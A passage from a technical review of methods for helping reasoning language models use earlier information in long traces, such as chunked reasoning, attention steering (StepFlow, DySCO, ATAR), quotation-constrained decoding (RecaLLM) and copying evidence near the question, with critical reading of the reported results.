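2. The system deletes everything except the question, the first 100 tokens of reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens.
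3. The model reads what remains and writes up to 4,000 more tokens.
4. The system repeats the deletion until the model answers or reaches a limit.

With five chunks, the model can write 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens, but it never has more than about 8,000 tokens of its own reasoning in context.

The method worked even with models not trained for it. The table compares ordinary reasoning of up to 32,000 tokens with chunked reasoning in three distilled DeepSeek models. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. Each cell shows accuracy in per cent, first with ordinary reasoning and then with chunked reasoning.

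| Model size | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.3 → 37.2 | 23.6 → 29.5 | 33.9 → 34.6 | 19.2 → 19.9 |
| 7 billion | 54.4 → 64.1 | 40.5 → 47.1 | 50.7 → 50.2 | 37.9 → 39.7 |
| 14 billion | 68.9 → 71.8 | 52.8 → 52.5 | 55.6 → 57.5 | 51.5 → 52.2 |

Ordinary reasoning in these models stops improving at about 32,000 tokens, whereas a model that only ever sees a short trace tends to keep going. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect that this extra reasoning explains part of the gains on AIME, so the gains do not prove that forgetting helps.

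Their training experiment is a fairer comparison because it held the length constant. They used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each with a limit of 24,000 tokens. The copy that reasoned in chunks matched or slightly outperformed the copy that could always see its full trace, so access to reasoning from many thousands of tokens earlier gave no measurable advantage on these tasks.

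### Why a plain window fails

The success of chunked reasoning seems to conflict with work on sparse attention, which saves time by letting each new token attend to only some of the earlier ones. *Less Is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's normal attention mass falls on the tokens that different methods keep. Qwen3-8B wrote up to 32,000 tokens on an AIME problem, and each method could keep 4,000 tokens.

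A method that kept the first few tokens and the most recent ones captured less than 65% of the attention mass in this trace, so more than a third of the model's attention went to the text in between. Another method, TidalDecode, selects tokens by their attention scores and captured about 75%. It preserved accuracy on needle-in-a-haystack tests but lost much of it on AIME problems. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to output length, because small selection errors compound over thousands of tokens.

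Their own method keeps both recent and distant text. It merges the older tokens that matter most to each attention head into one list for all heads, and reserves a quarter of the places for the most recent tokens. On the 2024 AIME, this preserved accuracy even when it left out up to 87.5% of the earlier tokens. A few layers still attend to the whole text to choose the tokens, so the model could return to a distant result when it became relevant. Long reasoning apparently needs some of the distant text, but only a small share.

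Delethink discards most of the distant text and still works, probably because it puts the question back at the start of every chunk and leaves the model with at least 4,000 tokens of continuous reasoning. Those tokens are likely to include a recent restatement of any result still in use. A window of 4,000 recent tokens, by contrast, loses most of the question once the trace grows longer than that. The two studies also measured different things, and low attention recall shows only that a method discards text the model would normally read, not that the model needed it.

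### When distant text is safe to ignore

Ignoring distant text does little harm when each step needs only the one before it, or when the model has restated everything it still needs. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open-weight models on chains of simple inferences about random symbols, where each conclusion leads only to the next. Most models still succeeded on chains of 128 steps. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model solved every chain it finished within the length limit, but a distilled 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved only 70%.

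Deleting earlier text makes tasks harder when the model has to use many results at once. Aghajohari and colleagues chose crosswords to stress-test Delethink because every word already found limits the words that cross it. Two large models did about as well with chunks as with the full trace on 7 × 7 grids, but did worse with chunks than with the full trace on 14 × 14 grids. The larger grid has four times as many squares, and the model loses any word it does not write down again before the next deletion.

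Models also differ in how much text they need to carry over. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, the distilled DeepSeek models were about as accurate with 1,000 tokens carried over as with 7,000. Qwen3-30B-A3B was more accurate with more text carried over on three of the four benchmarks, possibly because it was trained with much longer contexts. With chunks of 2,000 tokens, even the DeepSeek models almost never reached an answer within the limit.

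After deletion, the model also can no longer check a copy against its source. In the AIME example, with the whole trace in view, the model could have found the missing +36sinθ by looking back at its derivation. If only the faulty total had remained, the model would have needed some reason to suspect it was wrong and would have had to derive the term again from the question.

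## Repairs that change attention while the model writes

The most direct way to test whether fading attention causes errors is to raise the model's attention to an earlier step without changing the text. If the model then makes fewer mistakes, too little attention was probably part of the problem. Deleting or rewriting a step cannot show this, because it also changes the text.

Attention weights add up to 1, so raising attention to one step lowers attention to other text. Any improvement might come from that reduction rather than from the added attention. A convincing test therefore also needs a control that gives a similar boost to text other than the target step.

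### StepFlow's attention floor

StepFlow, the repair that Xu and colleagues based on their saliency maps, works while the model writes and needs no training. One of its two components acts in the bottom quarter of the model's layers, where it sets a minimum for the attention that each head gives to a protected part of the text.

While the model is reasoning, the protected text is the question, and it competes with all the reasoning written so far. While the model is writing its final answer, the protected text is the reasoning, and it competes with the answer so far. The floor is:

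floor = the smaller of √(B / (B + S)) and a cap

B is the number of protected tokens and S the number of tokens they compete with. Xu and colleagues set the cap at 0.15.

With a question of 200 tokens and 1,800 tokens of reasoning, the square root is √0.1, or 0.32, so the cap applies and the floor is 0.15. Suppose a head gives 0.03 of its attention to the question, 0.60 to the reasoning and 0.37 to everything else. StepFlow raises the question's share to 0.15 and leaves "everything else" at 0.37, so the reasoning gets the remaining 0.48. It does this by shifting the scores before the softmax:

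- Each question token gains ln(0.15/0.03) = ln 5 = 1.61.
- Each reasoning token loses 0.22, because ln(0.48/0.60) = ln 0.8 = −0.22.

Each question token now has five times its former weight, and each reasoning token has lost a fifth of its weight. The fraction lost is the same for a token in the latest line and a token 50 steps back, so the balance between near and distant reasoning does not change.

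### Carrying the previous step forward

StepFlow's other component changes the model's internal state and leaves attention weights alone. Whenever the model starts a new reasoning step, StepFlow averages the value vectors of all the tokens in the previous step, multiplies the average by 0.06, and adds the result to the internal state of the new step's first token. It does this in the top quarter of the layers.

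In a step of 30 tokens, each token's value is multiplied by 0.06/30, or 0.002. An average like this probably conveys the general content of a step better than it conveys an exact coefficient.

### Gains in accuracy

Xu and colleagues published StepFlow in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They tested it on five models and six benchmarks, running one model, GPT-OSS-20B, at two levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy rose in all 36 combinations of model, effort level and benchmark. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the repair for three of the benchmarks.

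| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.0 → 62.5 | 39.2 → 43.8 | 37.6 → 47.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 → 72.1 | 50.2 → 57.7 | 53.1 → 59.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 → 74.5 | 54.9 → 66.7 | 57.2 → 63.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 41.8 → 47.9 | 39.1 → 46.5 | 52.4 → 62.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 63.4 → 66.0 | 62.0 → 69.2 | 70.0 → 79.5 |
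| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 → 57.3 | 40.0 → 48.0 | 41.4 → 50.3 |

The 32-billion-parameter model gained 11.8 points on AIME 2025 but only 1.9 on AIME 2024. Each competition has 30 problems, so a few of them can change the score a lot, even though the researchers averaged 16 attempts at each problem.

The reported margins of error look too small. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort on AIME 2025, the range without StepFlow is 58.0% to 66.0%. A range that narrow would require the model's success rates on the 30 individual problems to have a standard deviation of only about 11 points. AIME problems run from fairly easy to very hard, so the real standard deviation is probably much larger.

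StepFlow slows the model down by 30% to 37%, so Xu and colleagues compared it with other ways to use extra computation. Averaged over the two AIME competitions, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 63.8% on its own and 70.6% with StepFlow. Letting the model write for longer, with the same amount of computation as StepFlow, gave 65.0%. Taking the most common of eight answers gave 70.2% but required eight times the original computation.

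They also report 66.5% for a vote between two answers, which is odd. Two answers either agree or tie, and if ties are broken at random, the expected accuracy is the same as for a single answer. The extra 2.7 points must come from a better way of breaking ties or from chance.

### The attention floor on its own

Xu and colleagues tested the two components separately on GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort. The result for the attention floor alone matters most for the causal question, because the other component doesn't change attention weights. The table also includes their result for a prompt that asks the model to plan before solving the problem.

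| Version | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 62.0% | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| Planning prompt, no repair | 66.0% | 68.5% | 75.8% |
| Attention floor only | 64.5% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Previous-step average only | 64.0% | 67.2% | 75.0% |
| Full StepFlow | 69.2% | 70.3% | 79.5% |

On every benchmark, the floor alone added fewer points (1.5 to 4.5) than the planning prompt did. Most of StepFlow's benefit therefore depends on the component that does not change attention weights, either by itself or together with the floor.

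That component was also tested with misplaced step boundaries. On GPQA-Diamond, moving each boundary by three tokens lowered scores by at most 0.8 points. Placing the boundaries at random lowered scores by 2.0 to 3.8 points, although the paper's text puts the largest loss at 2.0. With random boundaries, the three models scored only 0.4 to 1.6 points higher than without StepFlow.

GPT-OSS-20B scored 66.8% with random boundaries between reasoning steps, almost the same as with the floor alone. The floor doesn't use these boundaries, so randomizing them apparently removed the entire benefit of the previous-step average. This suggests that the average helps by passing on the content of a real step, not just by disturbing the model in a useful way.

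### The errors that StepFlow corrected

Xu and colleagues classified by hand the errors in AIME problems that the models solved only with StepFlow. Averaged over two models, 38% of the corrected errors were forgotten premises and 34% were arithmetic carry-forward failures. Another 10% to 14% were conceptual errors, and the rest were skipped steps.

The number of cases behind these percentages is unclear. The paper gives it as 60, the total number of problems in AIME 2024 and 2025. That would mean the models failed on every problem without StepFlow and succeeded on every one with it, which doesn't fit their accuracy. A count of 60 also doesn't fit the percentages for each model, one of which is 34%, because 20 out of 60 is 33% and 21 out of 60 is 35%. A sample of 50 cases per model would fit all the percentages.

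Even with a clear count, the 72% share of corrections would not show that StepFlow targets carry-forward failures. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 72 are carry-forward failures and 14 are conceptual. A repair that fixed a random half would correct about 36 carry-forward failures and 7 conceptual errors, so carry-forward failures would make up about 72% of its corrections. Xu and colleagues write that StepFlow corrects carry-forward failures at five to seven times the rate of conceptual errors, but they compare shares of the corrections. Calculating the rates would also require the number of errors of each type before the repair.

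They also argue that StepFlow helps most with long, fragile chains of reasoning, because its gains on LiveCodeBench were larger on harder problems. GPT-OSS-20B gained 3.4 points on easy problems, 13.8 on medium ones and 14.2 on hard ones. But the model already made few errors on the easy problems, so it had little room to improve there. StepFlow removed 34% of the errors on easy problems, 46% on medium ones and 23% on hard ones.

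Helping a model use information from earlier steps can also preserve mistakes. On problem 12 of AIME 2025, a model dropped an absolute value in its third step and built the next three steps on the wrong constraint. StepFlow made the model stick to the wrong result more reliably.

### StepFlow does not restore distant steps

Neither component gives the model direct access to a result from many steps back. During reasoning, the floor keeps a minimum amount of attention on the question and takes that attention away from earlier reasoning. The other component carries over only the previous step. That step may contain information from older steps, but only if the model used that information when writing it.

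While the model writes its final answer, the floor applies to the reasoning as a whole rather than to each step. If a head already gives 15% of its attention to the last reasoning step, that meets the floor, and StepFlow doesn't adjust the head, no matter how little attention the earlier steps receive.

With StepFlow, the model added the sines correctly on the AIME problem with the missing +36sinθ and reached 540. Xu and colleagues credit the attention floor with keeping the earlier derivation visible. But by their definition, the floor could only have lowered attention to that derivation, because the derivation was part of the reasoning. The model may instead have recomputed the 36 from the question, by dividing the 144 given there by 4. The previous-step average may also have helped, or the second attempt may have gone better by chance.

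Raising the cap on the floor did not improve StepFlow, whose accuracy varied by less than 1 point for caps between 0.1 and 0.5. The formula for the floor may explain this. With a 200-token question and 9,800 tokens of reasoning, the square root in the formula is 0.14, so every cap above 0.14 gives the same floor. The result is therefore weak evidence that the amount of attention hardly matters.

Xu and colleagues point out that StepFlow worked best in the layers where they had seen the problem. Extending it from a quarter of the layers at each end to a half lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2025 score from 66.7% to 62.3%. Because the wider version still included the original layers, swapping the two components or applying them only to the middle layers would have been a stricter test. The researchers call the causal link suggestive, and there is no known independent replication.

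### Steering towards the question and the current sub-goal

*Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Tian and Zhang, 2025) presents ATAR, a method that steers a model's attention towards specific parts of its own trace. The model alternates between plan steps, which each state a sub-goal, and actions, which carry them out. ATAR emphasizes the original question and the current plan step while the model writes an action, but only the question while the model writes the next plan step.

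The emphasis is stronger when the model is less certain. ATAR multiplies a base strength by the average of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token in the step. A single low-probability token therefore has a large effect. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, the factor is 1.1, but if one of them has a probability of 0.1 instead, the factor rises to 4.1.

The researchers tested six models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, none of them trained as a reasoning model. The table gives results for two of these models on MATH-500 and on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions.

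| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B, AQuA | Phi-4-mini, MATH-500 | Phi-4-mini, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 43.4% | 50.8% | 61.2% | 61.8% |
| Plans and actions, no steering | 47.6% | 53.1% | 55.4% | 58.7% |
| Fixed steering to the question only | 48.8% | 48.0% | 57.2% | 62.6% |
| Full ATAR | 50.2% | 55.5% | 62.6% | 68.5% |

Full ATAR beat the same format without steering in all four columns, so the gains did not come from planning alone. Fixed steering to the question was less reliable and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's AQuA score by 5.1 points. Phi-4-mini's MATH-500 score, however, ended only 1.4 points above ordinary reasoning, because the format of plans and actions lowered it by 5.8 points and steering raised it by 7.2.

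ATAR is also weaker evidence about attention than its name suggests. In the main experiments, it runs the model a second time with the chosen text masked and uses the result to adjust the scores of the possible next tokens. This increases the chosen text's influence on the output without changing attention weights.

Zhang, Tian and Zhang tried a method called PASTA, which changes the attention weights in selected heads, on an older Llama model. Accuracy on AQuA was 26.5%, compared with 24.2% for ordinary reasoning, 23.7% for a prompt that asked for a plan first, and 29.2% for the usual version of ATAR. But the experiment did not include ATAR's format of plans and actions without steering, so we can't tell how much the change in attention contributed.

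The variant most relevant to locality bias emphasized every earlier plan step as well as the current one. If models needed help to look further back, this variant should have done better than full ATAR. On AQuA it did worse, scoring 53.1% with Llama-3.1-8B and 65.0% with Phi-4-mini. The researchers think the extra steps diluted the emphasis. The differences are only six and nine questions, and plan steps state goals, not results, so the test provides little evidence about lost coefficients.

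Emphasizing only the current plan step was even worse, lowering Llama-3.1-8B's AQuA score to 40.9%, almost 10 points below ordinary reasoning. A model that focuses on its current sub-goal can apparently attend too little to the overall problem.

### Raising attention to the right text at each token

*DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that too little attention can cause errors. One of its tasks gives a model a long list of links between points and asks for the path from one point to another. Each point on the path has a single outgoing link, so the model only has to look up one link after another, and researchers know exactly which text it needs at every step.

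As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. A small group of attention heads that specialize in retrieval still ranked the correct link among the top 5% at most steps, but the attention they gave it fell sharply. The model could apparently still locate the link, but dilution had weakened the signal.

DySCO uses these heads to guide the rest of the model. For every new token, it does the following:

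1. It runs the lower and middle layers and records where the retrieval heads attend.
2. It selects the tokens that receive most of this attention.
3. It multiplies their weights by a constant, β, in every head, rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1, and runs the whole model.

If the selected tokens hold 20% of a head's attention and β is 3, their share rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 43%.

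The experiments include the controls that StepFlow lacks. In one, randomly chosen heads selected the text to boost. In another, the selection stayed fixed after the start. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores on the path task and on LongBench v2, a benchmark of reasoning over long documents.

| Version | Path task, 16K tokens | LongBench v2, 64K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 19 | 43.4 |
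| Random heads select the text | 20 | 47.0 |
| Selection stays fixed | 23 | 47.5 |
| DySCO | 33 | 51.2 |

On the path task, boosting text selected by random heads barely helped, so the gain depended on giving attention to the right link at the right time. On LongBench v2, the same random selection produced almost half of the gain, which suggests that part of the benefit there depends little on finding the right text.

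Increasing attention with DySCO only partly solved the problem. The model still failed on two-thirds of the 16,000-token paths, and its score at 32,000 tokens rose only from 1 to 2. The larger Qwen3-32B improved from 21 to 33 at that length.

The links were in the prompt, and Ye, Zhang and colleagues designed DySCO for inputs much longer than the output. Their results therefore show that weak attention can cause retrieval errors, but not that this happens when a model retrieves its own earlier results. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) provides similar evidence for prompts. It reports that emphasizing the middle of a long context improves recall there enough to reverse the usual U-shaped curve.

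### Breaking loops

Another intervention changes attention to the trace itself, but targets a different failure, in which models repeat themselves until they run out of space. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, using prompts designed to cause such loops in five open-weight reasoning models.

When one system detects a loop or endless reconsideration, it resets the split of attention between the prompt and the generated text to that of normal traces. It also reduces attention to words that the model attends to much more in its own output than in the prompt. On average, these changes cut the share of runs that ended in a loop from 37.0% to 27.2%. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose in four of the five models and fell by 0.8 points in the other.

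The result shows that changing attention during reasoning can prevent a failure. It is less clear that neglect of the prompt caused the failure, because reducing attention to repeated words might break a loop by itself. In addition, the paper's formula for the prompt's share of attention adds up the weights on the generated text rather than the prompt, so it is hard to tell which way attention had shifted.

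### When more attention does not help

Too much steering can do harm. *AI Steerability 360* (2026) includes a test that used PASTA to emphasize the prompt's instructions in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Beyond a certain strength, answer quality fell further and the model also followed the instructions less well.

Training a model to attend more to its input has had disappointing results too. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports that rewarding a model for attending to an image while it reasoned improved accuracy little or not at all, and clearly lowered it on some tasks. The researchers suspect that the reward disturbed what the model had already learned, and that a model can attend to an image without using it well.

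Changing the internal states of attention heads, instead of their weights, is no more reliable. *ChainSearch* (2026) tested this by pushing the heads' activity in directions associated with correct reasoning. On 256 problems, one version corrected five answers and spoiled four, and another corrected three and spoiled seven. Changing either the most promising heads or randomly chosen ones gave no consistent improvement.

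## Repairs that restate information near where it is needed

Other repairs copy the distant fact into recent text, where the model is usually good at using it, instead of changing the model's attention. Some train the model to make the copies itself, while others have a program insert them.

If restating a fact near where it is needed improves the model's answers, the fact was recoverable and its placement mattered. The improvement does not prove that fading attention caused the errors, because restating the fact changes more than its distance. It also separates the fact from the distracting text around it, may put it into a more convenient format, and adds tokens, which give the model more computation before it answers. What a repair shows about attention therefore depends on what it was compared with.

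### Quotations that must be exact

Whitecross and Rahimi found that models often fail to copy a dictionary entry after solving a mathematics problem. In response, they built RecaLLM (April 2026), a pair of models trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that can quote earlier text in the middle of their reasoning. One special token starts the quotation and another ends it. Between them, the model can write only text that already occurs in the prompt or in its own trace.

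To enforce this, the system finds every place where the text quoted so far occurs and lists the tokens that come next. It sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them a probability of zero. The token that ends the quotation is always allowed.

Suppose the model in the AIME example opens a quotation just before it adds the sines. For simplicity, treat each number, symbol and function name as one token, and assume that plus signs occur only in these four expressions:

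- (75 + 117i)z + (96 + 144i)/z
- 4(cosθ + i sinθ)
- 24cosθ + 36sinθ
- 300cosθ − 468sinθ + 24cosθ + 36sinθ

The model could then quote the missing term as follows:

1. It can start with any token in the text, and picks "+".
2. A plus sign occurs in seven places, followed by "117", "(", "144", "i", "24" or "36". The model picks "36".
3. "+36" occurs in two places, both followed by "sin", so the model must write "sin" or end the quotation.
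4. "θ" follows in the same way.
5. The model ends the quotation and goes on to add −468 and 36.

The restriction makes a quotation exact but not necessarily relevant. At the second step, the model could have picked "24" and quoted the cosine term instead. The restriction also does not force the model to use what it has quoted. The real AIME model dropped +36sinθ immediately after copying it correctly into the line above, so another copy might not have prevented the error.

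### Teaching a model when to quote

In the first of two training stages, Whitecross and Rahimi collected correct solutions from six other models and had GPT-5.2 rewrite them so that they quoted the source whenever they relied on it. This gave 1,795 usable traces, enough to teach the format.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on 20,000 examples from ten kinds of task, none longer than about 10,000 tokens. Some of the tasks, such as short mathematics problems, need no lookup, so the model also had to learn when not to quote. Apart from a small constant, the reward was:

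R = 0.2F + 0.4(A + Q)/2 + 0.4√(AQ)

F, A and Q are scores from 0 to 1 for the format, the answer and the quotations. With perfect format, a correct answer without any useful quotation earns 0.4, while a half-right answer with half-right quotations earns 0.6. The square root therefore favours attempts that do reasonably well on both the answer and the quotations.

Q depends on how much the quotations overlap with the passages that hold the evidence. If a passage has 100 characters and the model quotes 50 of them, the overlap is 2 × 50/(100 + 50), or 0.67. An answer with that overlap gets the full score on a question about a document, where the threshold is 0.4, but not on a dictionary lookup, where it is 0.9. Too many quotations lower the score. The models began this stage with 20 to 40 quotations per answer and soon settled at 5 to 7, which overlapped more with the evidence.

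### What RecaLLM achieved

The table shows percentage accuracy before and after training. Short prompts have 4K to 32K tokens, and long prompts have 64K to 128K. RULER is the long-text benchmark from the training experiments.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup, short | 73.6 → 98.3 | 81.5 → 98.3 |
| Direct lookup, long | 47.1 → 94.5 | 29.5 → 86.8 |
| Lookup after reasoning, short | 23.0 → 97.6 | 13.3 → 90.9 |
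| Lookup after reasoning, long | 7.5 → 86.3 | 1.2 → 51.7 |
| RULER, 128K | 66.8 → 82.9 | 42.2 → 66.4 |

Before training, solving a problem first lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on short prompts by about 51 points. After training, the difference was less than 1 point. The gains also extended to prompts more than ten times as long as those in training. Practice explains some of the improvement, because 2,000 of the training examples were the same kind of lookup. The models also improved on RULER, a more independent test. They gained much less on tasks that require long answers, and the Llama model became worse at summaries.

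Two variants of the Qwen model show which parts of the design mattered. After reasoning, the full version answered 92.8% of lookups correctly, averaged over all prompt lengths. A version trained without the reward for good quotations answered 88.6% correctly, and a version that could write anything inside a quotation answered 72.1%, still far above the original model. This last version did better than the full version on questions about documents, where exact wording matters less.

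The restriction adds about 20 points here without improving attention. In the recall test, Qwen3-8B gave a wrong value for key 2880 even after the researchers supplied "2880,". RecaLLM's rule would have forced the model to continue with the correct value or stop, unless "2880," also occurred elsewhere. A text search would have copied the value, however weakly the model attended to the entry.

Whitecross and Rahimi did not train a version of RecaLLM on the same tasks without quotations, so it is uncertain how much the quoting itself helps. The closest comparison is LoongRL's 7-billion-parameter model, which had no special quotations. It scored 76.8 on RULER at 128K, against RecaLLM's 82.9, but the two models had different training data.

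A model that can quote does not always do so. In prompts of 96K and 128K tokens, the Llama version quoted less often and its accuracy fell sharply, partly because it sometimes failed to start a lookup.

### Copying the numbers next to the operation

RecaLLM can quote from its own trace, but its training rewarded only quotations from the prompt. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address the problem of carrying results forward more directly in *The Imitation Game*. They wrote programs that solve 18 kinds of problem and print every step as text, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the output. The format imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time.

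The model starts every step by writing out the values it needs before computing. To find −5259 in a sorted list of 11 numbers, for example, it copies the list with its index numbers and compares the middle value, 3514, with the target. The target is smaller, so in the next step the model copies only the five numbers to the left and compares the new middle value, −4195. After two more steps it finds the target at index 1, without needing to go back to the original list.

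Hua and colleagues also trained versions that did not write out the values first. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of these versions in per cent, followed by that of the full method, on inputs longer than any in training. For binary search, the training lists had 5 to 20 numbers, the medium test lists 21 to 40, and the long test lists 41 to 70.

| Type of problem | Medium inputs | Long inputs |
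|---|---|---|
| Comparing numbers | 90.2 → 94.2 | 88.0 → 90.0 |
| Binary search | 92.4 → 98.6 | 88.2 → 89.2 |
| Population growth | 73.8 → 90.0 | 67.6 → 84.4 |
| Enumeration | 64.2 → 96.0 | 63.6 → 92.6 |
| Greedy algorithm | 45.6 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 62.0 |
| Dynamic programming | 80.8 → 90.2 | 74.8 → 71.8 |

Copying made little difference to comparing numbers, which mostly needs nearby information. It helped much more with the greedy algorithm and enumeration. Hua and colleagues attribute the variation to how strongly each task depends on distant information, which is consistent with a locality explanation. But the tasks differ in other ways, and copying slightly reduced accuracy on long dynamic programming problems.

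The gains probably don't come from wording, because bare symbolic traces worked about as well as traces in full sentences. Extra computation is harder to rule out, since the version without copying also wrote less per step. Attention maps show the model attending to the copied values, but this is to be expected when the copies are right next to the calculation. Training on one task also did little for other tasks, even those that use the same type of algorithm.

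### Using attention to choose what to copy

A program can also insert the copies if it can identify the facts the model needs. Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2025) use the model's attention to identify them in *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens*. One of their test texts hides among 32,000 tokens the statements that Nancy is 92 and that Quinn is 77 years younger than Nancy. When asked for Quinn's age, a model may find the second statement but then write that it does not know Nancy's age.

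Their method, Attrieval, needs no training:

1. The model reasons about the question and gives a first answer.
2. The program records how much attention the tokens of this attempt gave to each clause of the input, using the last quarter of the layers.
3. It discards clauses that almost every token attended to, because they are probably attention sinks.
4. It copies the ten remaining clauses with the highest average attention to a place just before the question.
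5. The model answers again.

On these puzzles, Attrieval raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B at 32K tokens from 14% to 57%. A variant reached 61% by using only the ten tokens of the first attempt whose predictions depended most on the input. The larger Llama-3.1-8B rose from 70% to 81%. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that combine facts from several documents, it rose from 29% to 45% at the same length. Gains on HotpotQA, a similar set, were small or absent. Each figure comes from 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

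Attrieval works because a model can attend to a fact without mentioning it. In one puzzle that a model failed, the neglected statement at first ranked about as high in attention as the statement the model used. At least in that case, the model attended to the fact but did not write a step that used it.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the first attempt's reasoning with 150 random words and measured the attention from those words instead. The smaller Llama model's average score still rose from 47 to 65, compared with 74 for real reasoning. Two-thirds of the gain therefore required no relevant reasoning, perhaps because the planted statements stand out from the surrounding essays.

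Another test put the correct facts after the long text, so the selection of facts could not be wrong. Accuracy recovered to about 85% of its level without the long text. Most of the loss in these puzzles therefore came from failing to find the facts, but some remained even when the facts were nearby.

### Copying compared with raising attention

*ReContext* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, July 2026) presents a similar method. Before the model writes anything, the method finds the tokens in the document that receive the most attention from the last eight tokens of the prompt. It copies the sentences around them and inserts the copies between the document and the question. It then repeats the selection with the copies included, which can find further evidence. The model then answers with the full document still in the prompt.

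Zhao and colleagues tested ReContext with three small models on eight benchmarks with 128K tokens of text. It raised average accuracy from 24% to 30%. On three of the benchmarks, a second round of selection raised the average score from 17 to 22, and further rounds added little.

They also tested DySCO, which raises attention to selected tokens instead of copying them. The published accuracies average 24.2% for the unmodified models, 24.8% for DySCO and 30.2% for ReContext. If weak attention to the evidence were the only obstacle, DySCO should have gained more, because it strengthens that attention directly. However, the methods also choose different text, and DySCO boosts separate tokens while ReContext copies whole sentences.

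The models in that comparison also answered without a reasoning trace. With thinking enabled, on a smaller set of tests, Qwen3-4B averaged 28.0 on its own, 31.2 with DySCO and 32.6 with ReContext. Copying may therefore have only a small advantage over raising attention for models that reason before answering.

The paper proves that each added copy moves the model's internal state closer to the answer. The proof assumes that the answer already receives more attention than any other token, so it does not explain how copying could help the model use a fact it had been neglecting.

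### When the distant copy works better

*Trace as State* (Zou and Tang, September 2026) found that a nearby copy of information can be much less useful than a distant one. Zou and Tang had a model attempt a long task five times, then ran it again with the five reasoning traces placed either before the document or after it, right before the question. The traces helped more when they came before the document, which would not be expected if closeness to the answer were what mattered.

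Across three large models and several benchmarks, putting the traces first gave the higher score in 26 of 27 comparisons. The differences were largest on Parents, a task in which the model searches a list of links about 256,000 tokens long for every point that links to a given one. GLM-5.2 found the exact set in 66.4% of its first attempts. With the traces added, it found the set 83.2% of the time when they came after the list and 100% of the time when they came before it.

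The causal mask, which hides later text, may explain this. If the model knows which point to look for when it reads the list, it can mark the relevant links as it goes, but learning this afterwards doesn't change the list's stored keys and values.

Zou and Tang illustrate this with a worst-case calculation. Suppose a system starts in one of four states, and a long message describes how each state will change. A reader who knows the starting state in advance only has to track the current state, which takes 2 bits. A reader who learns it at the end must remember where each of the four starting states would lead, which takes 8 bits because there are 4⁴ = 256 possibilities. For m states, learning the starting state last raises the requirement from log₂m to m·log₂m bits. A transformer can look back at the text, so the calculation motivates the method but does not prove that transformers need this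 much memory.

The study also has more thorough controls than the studies of the other repairs. The table shows how often DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the exact answer on Parents and on a second task, which asks for the points a given number of links away.

| What the model received | Parents | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Document, then question | 29.2% | 31.6% |
| Question both before and after the document | 53.0% | 33.4% |
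| Document and question, both twice | 50.0% | 49.0% |
| First answers, then document and question | 45.4% | 35.4% |
| Traces from other problems, then document and question | 14.2% | 22.4% |
| Traces and question, no document | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| Document, then traces and question | 43.0% | 41.8% |
| Traces, then document and question | 81.8% | 58.8% |

Traces from other problems made the model perform worse, so neither the format nor the extra text explains the gain. Rereading alone helped, but less than rereading with the right traces. Putting the traces after the document worked about as well as leaving the document out, which suggests that the model then relied on its old reasoning and hardly used the document.

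In the control that put the question both first and last, Zou and Tang counted 160 of 500 answers to the second task as unfinished and scored them as wrong. This may explain why that arrangement helped so little on that task.

The gain is also unlikely to come from copying earlier answers. Using the answer key to pick the best of the model's five first attempts would have given only 50.0% on Parents. The researchers kept only the first 50,000 characters of each trace, which would often have cut off its conclusion.

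This is strong evidence that the position of information matters, but the effect is the opposite of what locality bias would predict. The traces helped most when they were more than 200,000 tokens away from the answer. They probably influenced the answer through the list, which fits the theory that early text can act through later tokens.

### Images and repeated questions

When a model reasons in text, it often refreshes its context by repeating a phrase such as "triangle ABC" or "equation (1)", but it cannot rewrite an image this way. After finding that removing the image halfway through a model's reasoning had little effect, Sun and colleagues designed a repair that shows the image again, by default at the midpoint. The system inserts a sentence such as "Let me see the image again", followed by a compressed copy of the image that uses fewer tokens, leaving more room for attention to the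 text.

Sun and colleagues' models beat the previous best by an average of 3.4 points on five mathematics benchmarks. Some of this gain may come from training on about 200,000 selected long solutions rather than from the second look at the image.

Many models repeat the question at the start of their reasoning without being told to. *Echoes as Anchors*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports that when a model does this, its middle layers attend more strongly from the answer to the text that leads into it.

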